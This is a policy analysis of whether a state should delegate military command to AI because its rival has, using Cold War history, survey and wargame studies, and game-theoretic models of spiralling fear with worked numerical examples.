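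Neorealists would advise a state to judge a rival by its capabilities instead of its intentions. This works badly for AI in command. Any military advanced enough to be a serious rival will probably have the technology to delegate, so a state judging by capability alone would have to treat every serious rival as if it had already delegated. A rival's restraint would then be irrelevant, as it is under the second premise.

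Yoder and Haynes (2021) tested part of this debate in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. They describe offensive realists as believing that states have to assume the worst about each other, and their opponents as believing that peaceful states can always find a gesture that gives up enough to be convincing but is not too risky to make. Participants reassured each other some of the time, but they cooperated significantly less often than a model of rational players predicted, and the results depended heavily on how much trust they started with. Two militaries that already suspect each other of delegating would start with very little trust.

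### The missile gap and later forecasts

During the Cold War, American officials had to estimate Soviet nuclear forces they could not fully see. Later evidence showed that some of their estimates were far too high and others far too low.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This feared shortfall became known as the "missile gap". In February 1960, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. By September 1961, after a year of satellite photography, they had cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been four, fewer than the United States had.

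The American belief in a missile gap came mainly from misjudging a probability. Analysts were trying to estimate what the Soviet Union was likely to build, and they disagreed. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was weaker than he wanted the Americans to believe, and his bluff encouraged them to build more. A government today could make Khrushchev's mistake by exaggerating how much control AI has over its forces.

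In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, US defense secretary Robert McNamara recalled that when he took office in 1961, the Soviet Union had a very small missile force but the industry to build a large one. He had no evidence that it planned to use that industry to the full, but he could not be sure, so the United States greatly expanded its Minuteman and Polaris missile forces. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. He did not regard the decision as a mistake, because nobody had that information at the time.

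McNamara said that a planner must prepare for "the worst plausible case", which is narrower than everything the Soviet Union might conceivably do. In terms of the worked example, he faced a low or moderate p and a very large d, and the country could afford protection. Delegation is less attractive as insurance because a state that delegates as a precaution gives up some of the control it hoped to keep, whereas the extra missiles stayed under human command.

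Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, disputed the idea that the United States regularly overestimated the Soviet threat. In his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts were too low, and in many cases the Soviet force exceeded even the top of the predicted range.

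His finding seriously challenges the view that governments always exaggerate a rival's strength. It does not contradict the missile gap story, because the forecasts came later and some analysts may have become more cautious after that embarrassment. It is also consistent with McNamara having hedged. Many of the forecasts were McNamara's own, so he built more missiles than he later thought necessary and then underestimated how many the other side would build. He could do both because forecasting what a rival will probably do is separate from deciding how much risk to accept.

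Scholars still disagree about why the Soviet Union built so many missiles in the later 1960s. If it was responding to the American build-up, which McNamara intended as insurance, then that build-up helped cause the danger it was meant to guard against. If Soviet leaders would have built the missiles anyway, the American build-up was more justified than he thought.

Satellite evidence settled the argument about the missile gap within about a year. Without similar evidence of whether a rival has delegated military decisions to AI, a mistaken belief either way might last much longer.

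### How people misjudge a rival

An error in p can change a government's decision even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. Suppose p is 20 percent but officials believe it is 40. With the original numbers, they will delegate and face an average loss of 3.2, when the average loss under human control would have been 2. Psychology gives some reason to expect such errors, particularly between China and the United States.

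Butterfield worried that leaders fail to see a rival's fear. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for the same failure among ordinary people, using matching survey experiments in China and the United States. The answers in both countries were consistent with the security dilemma, and the pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

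They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, notes that the effect depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary. Someone convinced that the rival is hostile will probably imagine a hostile planner and come away more worried.

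In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that scholars expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the other side's own fear. None of these reduced the sense of threat much.

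Part of the difficulty is that guessing what frightens other people is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. Landau-Wells asked half of 839 Americans why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and had the other half guess those reasons. Overall, the guesses were more accurate than chance, but guesses from people who did not see the issue as dangerous themselves were not. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly help. An officer who considers his own side's command software harmless may have the same trouble imagining why a rival fears it.

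*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that, across three waves of an experiment with 6,292 respondents, asking people to consider another country's perspective modestly increased their support for agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. The whole effect came from people with weak party loyalties. Respondents were considering a possible agreement, and sympathy may come more easily in that setting than during a rival's military build-up.

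The experts who run military commands may not differ much from the public. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists had overstated the gap between the two. Committees do not reliably correct individual errors either. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and then revise it less in response to new information. If the same holds for beliefs about delegation, a staff that begins with a high p would be slow to lower it.

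Haste probably makes this worse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. One of their four studies was an experiment that put people under time pressure, as commanders fear a faster, AI-driven opponent would do to them. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy finds that feeling powerful also makes people overestimate threats. He sees this pattern in American experiments and in Cold War government documents, where a stronger sense of American power went with a greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

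Specialists on the two countries have biases too. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, warns that American observers tend to interpret Chinese decisions through their own way of thinking, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. An American planner might therefore expect China to use AI as the Pentagon would, and a Chinese planner might see any American AI system as preparation for an attack.

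Career pressure can also lead a government to rate a rival as more threatening than its own experts privately believe. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Opinions varied, but many participants described "hawkflation" or groupthink, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Opinions that people keep to themselves have little influence on policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that the more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely the president was to choose confrontation, whatever his own inclinations.

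## Whether automation is the best reply to automation

A government that is certain its rival has handed command to AI still has to decide whether to do the same. In the worked example, certainty means that p is 1, and the rule for delegating becomes c < d. The state should copy its rival only if it would lose more by being the slower side than by delegating. The third premise in the argument for a delegation spiral is that being slower is always worse, but this depends on what the state would delegate. A missile shield may need automation whether people or AI command the incoming missiles, and a nuclear launch rarely benefits from it. Of these three functions, only theatre command can give a state reason to delegate because its rival has.

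### Complements and substitutes

Two sides' choices can be strategic complements, as in the Stag Hunt, where each side does best to match the other. They can also be strategic substitutes, where the more one side does something, the less attractive it becomes to the other. For example, when one oil producer pumps more, the price falls and the others gain less by pumping more themselves.

In the worked example, delegating rather than keeping human control changes a state's result by m − c if the rival is human-led and by d − c if the rival has delegated. Delegation is therefore a complement whenever d is larger than m, meaning that the rival's delegation makes the state's own more attractive. With the original numbers (c = 4, m = 1, d = 10), delegating leaves the state 3 worse off against a human-led rival and 6 better off against an automated one.

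Copying a rival's automation can become more attractive and still be a mistake. If d were only 3, delegating would leave the state 3 worse off against a human-led rival and 1 worse off against an automated one. The rival's automation would give the state less reason to avoid delegation, but the state should still avoid it.

The example also assumes that each side loses no more than c when both forces are automated, but two very fast forces might set each other off. If x is the extra loss from that, the state should copy its rival only if c + x < d. With the original numbers, human control is the better reply once x is above 6. Above 9, delegation becomes a substitute, meaning that each side has less reason to delegate after the other has done so.

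A state can also answer a rival's AI with decoys, jamming, more missiles or better-protected command posts. If these work, they reduce d and therefore the state's reason to copy its rival.

### Why a government might copy its rival

The usual reason for answering automation with automation is speed. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre predicts that drone swarms will pose threats that change too quickly for people to respond, and that militaries will counter them with more autonomy of their own. As militaries hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will no longer be able to supervise everything and will have to trust the machines.

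Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, describes the attraction of autonomous weapons in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Hundreds or thousands of cheap vehicles could coordinate an attack and overwhelm an opponent before it understood what was happening. They could also keep fighting when an enemy jammed their communications, unlike remotely piloted drones, which depend on a link to their operators. Jamming therefore gives a military a reason to automate even if the force doing the jamming is entirely under human command.

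A government may also fear losing its leaders or its communications before it can respond. According to AI Frontiers, leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and decide what to do. Hypersonic glide weapons cut that to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. A government could prepare by authorising machines or junior officers to retaliate if its leaders were dead or cut off. This fear is a strong reason to delegate, but it has little to do with whether the rival has delegated, since a rival whose officers make every decision can still have accurate missiles and skilled hackers.

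The rival's speed matters more in another case described by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). If a government expected to lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, it might plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Or it might give lower-ranking officers advance authority to launch, which strategists call predelegation.

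Copying a rival's automation could make sense even without time pressure if the rival's AI made better decisions than people do. Tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes, as Horowitz points out, and algorithms might make fewer. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions, but warn that AI improves unevenly and may miss things that people grasp intuitively.

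Leaders may also overestimate how much a lead in AI matters. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet the German fleet remained a serious threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 16 percent as many nuclear warheads. AI Frontiers argues that policymakers would not tolerate such a gap in AI, because they equate falling behind with losing everything. A government that thinks this way has a very high d, whether or not the facts justify it.

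A military might try to benefit from better machine judgment by giving its officers AI advice and leaving the decisions to them. However, Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The research is more than 25 years old and the aids were much simpler than today's AI, but officers who rely on AI advice could make the same errors.

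Public opinion can make copying easier. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) describes its author's 2013 survey, in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) used a survey experiment to test whether that opposition depended on circumstances. Horowitz later said in a lecture on his findings that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that American adversaries are already developing and deploying such weapons (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). People were also more supportive when told that the weapons would protect American forces.

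*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a newer experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found no significant effect from whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned the weapons an adversary had. News of a rival's autonomous weapons probably makes it politically easier to match them. It would have less effect on delegation inside a headquarters, which most voters would never hear about.

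Some governments may want to automate for reasons that have nothing to do with a rival. Horowitz suggests that an autocrat who distrusts his soldiers might like robotic forces that a few loyal officers can run from a central command post. He would still want them if another state held back from automating.

### Why copying may be a mistake

An enemy can deceive an automated system by corrupting the data it learns from, planting hidden flaws in it, or leaving false information for it to find, which Scharre compares to laying land mines. Even simple automation can go badly wrong. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system was working. CNAS recounts that after the second incident the military in effect took Patriot out of use for the rest of the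 invasion of Iraq. A headquarters that had to switch off its AI in the middle of a war might have no staff left who could plan without it.

A rival that delegates to AI also gives its opponents something new to attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from 2023 in which some players knew how much AI their opponent used. Those players discussed slowing the opponent down by confusing the software that helped its leaders analyse the crisis. Deceiving a machine may well be cheaper than building a faster one, but it is risky if the same software warns of nuclear attack. CSIS cautions that a state blinded in this way might retaliate automatically.

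Political leaders also want to control how far a war escalates. Laird cites the scholar Alexander George, who saw a basic tension between what makes a military operation effective and what leaders need to stay in charge of events. The United States gained an advantage by acting faster than Iraq or Serbia could respond, but doing the same to a nuclear power could leave its leaders no time to consider a way out. A machine programmed to exploit every opening might also attack during a pause that the other side meant as an offer to talk.

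Something like this happened in a wargame that RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), where the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation nobody had intended. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. In a real crisis, a government might also delegate more to show that it was serious, not because it needed the speed. The game predates today's AI and shows only that such escalation can happen, but it is a reason to think x is above zero.

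### Missile defence

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave an example involving Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield that would be partly in space, while discussing the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In his scenario, reported by SecurityWeek, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He also told Pirate Wires that stationing people in orbit to do this work would be impractical. AI might have to tell a missile from a decoy and choose an interceptor that suits the missile's trajectory.

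An operator could press a button in 90 seconds but could do little to check what the machine had found. The approval would be nominal, and waiting for it would use up time. People can still decide beforehand when to switch the shield on, which areas it covers and what kinds of object it may attack.

The United States would have the same 90 seconds if a Chinese general had personally ordered the launch. The deadline comes from the missile's speed, so the case for automating missile defence does not depend on p. In the terms of the worked example, m and d are both larger than c, so the state should automate regardless of what it believes about its rival's command. Two states could automate their missile defences for this reason without fearing each other's AI. Missile defences may still alarm a rival by threatening its ability to retaliate, as the makers of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty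 understood, but they would be just as alarming under human control.

### Nuclear launch

Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons usually allows more time than missile defence does, and a mistake would be far worse. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An AI in his place would have learned mostly from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

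Suppose the United States discovered that Russia's missiles could launch without a human order. American submarines would be no easier to find. Automating the submarines' missiles would not protect them, and it would add a second machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Copying Russia would make sense if automation helped Russia destroy American weapons before the United States could use them, but a state can prevent that by making its weapons hard to destroy.

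AI Frontiers goes further and argues that no leader would give up the most important decision of their life to a machine. It adds that militaries need AI to find small moving targets, but nuclear targets are large and usually chosen in advance. The argument is convincing for leaders who expect to survive long enough to make the decision, but those who don't may be more willing to delegate it.

Horowitz builds his theory on that difference, arguing that nuclear-armed states take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automation may offer speed and endurance but be somewhat less reliable. A state whose weapons will survive gains little from the extra speed and has good reason to avoid the unreliability, while a state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first minutes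 of an attack may accept the lower reliability.

He offers a few examples that fit. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and in 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted people on board the new B-21. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting because they see themselves as vulnerable.

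The theory also describes how trust in a technology changes over time. At first people expect too much of a new technology and stop checking it for mistakes. Horowitz thinks this is when AI is most dangerous. Then, often after accidents, they trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles long after better ones were available. With experience, expectations come to match what the technology can do. If he is right, states are most likely to imitate a rival's delegation early on, and a bad accident could discourage them from doing so for years.

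Militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, and Horowitz writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about the effect on stability. His examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. Russia fits the theory imperfectly, because he attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons mainly to its weakness in conventional forces rather than to doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

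AI could also reduce the confidence the theory depends on by helping rivals track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to follow many launchers at once across a large country and hit them all before they moved. Underwater drones have limited size and power, and communicating under water is difficult. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligent attempts to find such forces, but they add that even unfounded fears might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

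### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the "dead hand", because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. According to Horowitz, most accounts agree on roughly how it worked. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to attack the United States.

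Someone had to activate Perimeter in a crisis, and officers received its order, but the system itself determined whether an attack had taken place and whether the country's military leadership could still respond. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some of what outsiders know comes from interviews with Soviet insiders in the early 1990s. War on the Rocks contrasts Perimeter's hard-coded rules with modern machine learning, whose decisions people may not be able to follow.

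The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, which was strange for a deterrent because an attacker cannot fear a system it has never heard of. But the system could have reassured the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less need to launch on an uncertain warning.

Perimeter shows that a nuclear power will automate part of a launch decision if it is frightened enough, but it is poor evidence that states copy each other's automation. Soviet leaders were afraid of American missiles, which were under human command, and the Americans could not have copied a system they did not know about. The United States had a similar arrangement, in which a person had to start the process and a machine then delivered the launch order to a commander in the field.

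### A wargame about vulnerable command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study what people do when they fear for their own nuclear command system. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, with sessions held at the Naval War College, at Stanford and online, among others. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the opening scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and claimed the region. In a more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

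The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that the rival could hack theirs, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. A successful attack would probably prevent the victim from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, 9 percent did, and all of those teams had a way to hack the rival. Among players whose team was vulnerable to hacking and could not hack back, 60 percent said in the milder scenario that the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the severe one.

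But many teams also tried to work around the vulnerability by predelegating nuclear launch or making it automatic. One team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Unlike the Soviet government, it planned to tell its rival about this. Schneider and colleagues say "many teams" took such steps but give no number. Predelegation still leaves the decision to people, though more junior ones, so only the plans for automatic launch resemble delegation to AI.

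The game supports the idea that fear of losing communications can lead to delegation. It does not test whether a rival's delegation has that effect, because no team learned that its rival had delegated anything. It also probably made automation look better than it is. The researchers deliberately gave teams an extreme vulnerability, no opponent responded to their plans, and nobody faced the consequences of an accidental launch, so the players had a high d and almost no c. A real government could also reduce its vulnerability by spreading its command network over more sites and connections. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that such networks survive attack better than centralised ones, though they are usually less efficient or harder to control.

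### Theatre command

Whether a rival has delegated command decisions to AI can matter a great deal in a theatre war. If an opponent's AI redirects its forces every few minutes, a staff that takes hours to revise its plans will keep responding to a situation that has already changed. Laird thinks fear of losing at machine speed could lead a state to escalate, possibly to the use of nuclear weapons.

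The 2026 war with Iran suggests that fast strikes do not necessarily produce a short war. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers, or about one every four minutes. No senior commander could have considered each one. Yet the fighting went on for months, as Iran tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Iran was much weaker, yet it did not lose everything in the first hours. This is limited evidence, because a war between equals could go differently, but it counts against assuming that d must be enormous.

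Decisions that could widen a war also come less often than individual strikes, and usually allow more time. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030 in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invading force. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think NATO was trying to disarm it. A commander with an hour to think could decide to leave those command posts alone, while software programmed to suppress air defences as quickly as possible might attack them first.

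Games that CSIS ran in 2023 suggest that a government unsure about a rival's AI may hit harder instead of automating. CSIS randomly divided 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, into a group that knew how much AI its nuclear-armed rival used and a group that did not. The groups did not differ significantly in their crisis strategy or in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the uninformed group chose a significantly stronger conventional response, hoping that a hard blow would end the fighting. The result is tentative because there were so few players, and the games did not measure whether they would have delegated their own decisions.

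Other states may be unable or unwilling to compete in autonomy. Laird expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles and a greater reliance on nuclear weapons, because it was short of money and had seldom matched American capabilities directly since the Cold War. Russia has spent far more on its military since invading Ukraine in 2022, which weakens the argument about money. If Laird was right about the rest, American automation could make nuclear war more likely without leading Russia to automate.

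A government facing a faster opponent in a theatre war could automate its defences against swarms and let AI assign individual targets, while its officers kept the decisions that might widen the war. This would remove part of the disadvantage of being slower, with fewer drawbacks than delegating everything. A rival would notice the force reacting faster but could not easily tell which decisions the officers had kept.

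## How doubt spreads between two cautious states

The fourth premise in the argument for a delegation spiral is that one state's delegation, real or suspected, leads its rival to delegate too. The rival had kept human control, but it now has more reason to fear being the slower side.

In this simple form, the premise follows from the worked example. A state delegates once it thinks p is above its threshold, and signs that the rival has automated its forces raise its estimate of p. But a spiral could also start before either state has automated anything. State B may expect A to delegate out of fear, and A may expect B to expect this. Economists and political scientists have modelled such reasoning since the 1950s, mostly to study surprise attacks and arms races. In their models, fear can spread between two governments that weigh the odds carefully, but only under conditions that some pairs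 of rivals will not meet.

### The householder and the burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such a chain could turn a small temptation to shoot into a large one, even between two people who reasoned correctly. He included the analysis in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

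He first tried writing the chain out as a list of probabilities: the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. This did not work, because each probability was a separate guess that the earlier ones did not determine.

Schelling then gave each side a fixed probability of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mistake, and assumed that both sides knew both probabilities. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking without reason, neither should strike first. The danger is too small to justify a strike, and because both sides know this, neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear. If each has an 80 percent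 chance, both attack. Both also attack if only one side's probability is above 50 percent, because the other side will strike in self-defence and the first, expecting this, will strike too.

Schelling was surprised to find that the chain of suspicions does not add to the danger in this case. The original danger either justifies a first strike by itself or stays the same. He also found that both sides can gain if surprise attacks are less likely to work. If such attacks succeeded only half the time, each side could tolerate a 75 percent chance of an irrational attack instead of 50 percent.

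Fear builds on itself if it changes how likely the burglar and the householder are to shoot, and not only whether shooting is their best choice. The burglar sees that the householder is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further. Suppose each man has a 10 percent chance of firing when calm, and adds to it half the chance he sees of the other firing. Both end up at 20 percent. If they add four fifths instead, they end up at 50 percent, and if they add nine tenths, both are certain to fire.

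Doubt can also spread between calm people who rely on a warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to lower its standard of evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the two sides settle at a higher level of danger or keep frightening each other until they attack. Schelling noted that a group voting on whether to attack could behave the same way. Each member votes yes or no, but if their thresholds differ, more of them will vote to attack as the danger grows.

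The warning system is the closest of Schelling's models to AI in command. A commander who fears a fast attack can let software act on weaker evidence, or give officers less time to object. After several such adjustments, each reasonable, human approval may be nominal even though nobody decided to delegate. Schelling also saw that two governments would find it hard to agree on less sensitive systems, because sensitivity depends largely on how people will interpret a warning, which inspecting the equipment cannot show.

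All these versions need some initial danger. If neither side could ever attack by mistake or out of malice, and both knew this, neither would have a reason to fear the other. With delegation, the initial danger might be a government that wants to delegate regardless of what its rival does, such as the autocrat in Horowitz's account who distrusts his own soldiers.

### What a rival's build-up reveals

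The two sides in Schelling's main model know the basic dangers from the start and learn nothing by watching each other. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, examined what a government should conclude when it sees a rival building up its arms. He found that a build-up can make a rational observer more afraid, whereas scholars had often explained growing suspicion between states by psychological bias.

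States in Kydd's model are either greedy (expansionist) or security seekers, which want only to be safe. Either kind may be trusting or fearful. A state does not know which kind its rival is or what its rival believes about it, and the intelligence it receives may be wrong. Both states choose whether to build weapons and whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, and Kydd notes that without that advantage two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

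In a simplified example, suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is greedy. Greedy states and fearful security seekers build, while trusting security seekers do not. If A thinks half of all security seekers are fearful, then out of ten possible versions of B, two build from greed, four build from fear and four do not build. When B builds, A's estimate of the chance that B is greedy rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, or two in six. A has made no mistake, but it is more afraid than before. If B had not built, A could have ruled out greed.

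The result depends heavily on how frightened A thinks B is. If A believes that only one security seeker in ten would build out of fear, B's build-up raises A's estimate of the chance that B is greedy from 20 percent to 71 percent. If A thinks that any security seeker in B's place would have built, it learns nothing from the build-up and its estimate stays at 20 percent. Butterfield worried about leaders who cannot imagine that anyone fears them. In this example, such leaders would see a rival's precautions as aggression because they reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about how much the rival fears them.

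Kydd also found that some states can show they are peaceful by holding back from building weapons. Weak states are especially likely to do so, as are states that would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war.

A government would have to judge whether a rival has delegated command to AI mostly from indirect signs, such as software purchases, exercises and fast reactions. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has delegated. Forces that have delegated always react within minutes, and so do half of all human-led forces with good AI advice. If A sees one fast reaction, it should raise its estimate, p, to 33 percent, which is the threshold in the worked example. A second fast reaction, if it is independent evidence, should raise p to 50 percent, and A delegates, even though B may only have given its officers better advice.

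### A cascade in numbers

Kydd's model has only a few kinds of state, and if greedy ones are rare enough, peaceful ones have no reason to arm. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that this result can fail when states differ by degree instead of falling into a few kinds.

In their model, two states each decide once, simultaneously, whether to acquire new weapons. The gains and losses (c, m and d) are the same as in the worked example, but each state now knows only its own c, the loss from acting, and has to guess its rival's. With AI in command, c would depend on how much a government trusts its software and fears an accident, and an outsider could easily misjudge both.

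Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, while m is 1 and d is 10. Each government can then reason as follows.

1. A state with c below 1 delegates whatever its rival does, because it gains more from delegating alone than it pays. There is an 11 percent chance that the rival is such a state.
2. So p is at least 11 percent. The rule from the worked example, c < pd + (1 − p)m, now tells every state with c below 2 to delegate.
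3. This makes p 22 percent, and every state with c below 3 should delegate.
4. This makes p 33 percent, and the reasoning continues in the same way until p is 100 percent.

If every state with c below t delegates, then p is t/9 and the rule becomes c < 1 + t. Each cutoff is one point higher than the last, so the process stops only when every state delegates.

This can happen without either government seeing the other delegate, because each works through all the steps before making its single choice. A state with c of 8 would keep human control unless p was above 78 percent, and it knows that only one possible rival in nine actively wants to delegate. It delegates anyway because it understands that a rival with c of 7 would do so after thinking about a state with c of 6. Both states would have been better off if neither had delegated. This is true even of the states with c below 1 that started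 the process, although each would most like to be the only one to delegate.

Very few such states are needed. If m were only 0.09, 1 percent of states would delegate without fearing anyone. The share of states that delegate would still climb to 100 percent, but in about 25 steps instead of nine.

The cascade needs what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which is that for every value of c, the share of states with a lower cost must be at least c/d. Costs spread evenly from 0 to 9 satisfy it when d is 10, because c/9 is never less than c/10. But suppose only 2 percent of states have c below 4, and the rest are between 4 and 9. Even if all the low-cost states delegate, p is 2 percent and the cutoff is 1.18, so a state with c of 4 has no reason to join them. Both sides might still delegate if each firmly expected the other to, but delegation is no longer the only outcome consistent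 with careful reasoning.

Each state must also be uncertain about the other's c. Suppose both governments know that B's c is 5, while A's remains secret. B might face one of the 11 percent of states that always delegate, but that risk justifies delegation only if B's c is below 2. A can work this out, and if it expects B to keep human control, it has no reason to delegate unless its own c is below 1. A can believe in B's restraint without inspecting its headquarters, because it knows B would lose a lot by delegating. A military whose command software had failed badly in public might be in B's position.

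The result is very different if d is 5 instead of 10, perhaps because a slower force can now survive the first attack. The rule becomes c < 1 + 4t/9. The same 11 percent of states delegate at the start. Fear of them raises the share to 16 percent, then 18, then 19, and the share stops rising at 20.

The 2004 paper excludes this case by assuming that every state's c is below d. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, include states whose c is above d, which they call "dominant strategy doves". If d is 5, a state with a c of 6 would keep its officers in charge even if it were certain its rival had delegated, so the third premise is false for such states and the fear cannot spread to every state.

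A state that assumes the worst skips this reasoning and delegates whenever c is below d. The table shows how often states would delegate under each approach, with c still spread evenly from 0 to 9 and m equal to 1.

| Loss from being the only one not to delegate (d) | Share delegating if states weigh the odds | Share delegating if states assume the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 56% |
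| 7 | 33% | 78% |
| 8 | 50% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

When d is 10, states that estimate the probabilities correctly still end up delegating, as states that assume the worst do from the start. Teaching governments to think about probabilities would therefore not preserve human control.

When d is 5, most of the damage comes from the worst-case assumption itself. Under it, 56 percent of states delegate: 11 percent that would have delegated anyway, 9 percent that have good reason to be afraid, and 36 percent that delegate only because they ignored the odds. The chance that both states keep human control is 64 percent if both weigh the odds and 20 percent if both assume the worst.

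Worst-case thinking also affects states that don't share it. With d at 5, a careful state that believes its rival assumes the worst should put p at 56 percent. It would then delegate in 36 percent of cases instead of 20 percent. This is true even if its belief is wrong, so a widespread belief that other governments assume the worst can do harm even if none of them does.

The share also rises unevenly, by only 7 points as d goes from 2 to 5, but doubling as d goes from 8 to 10. A government near the top of that range could turn a limited problem into a general one by slightly exaggerating how badly it would suffer from being slower.

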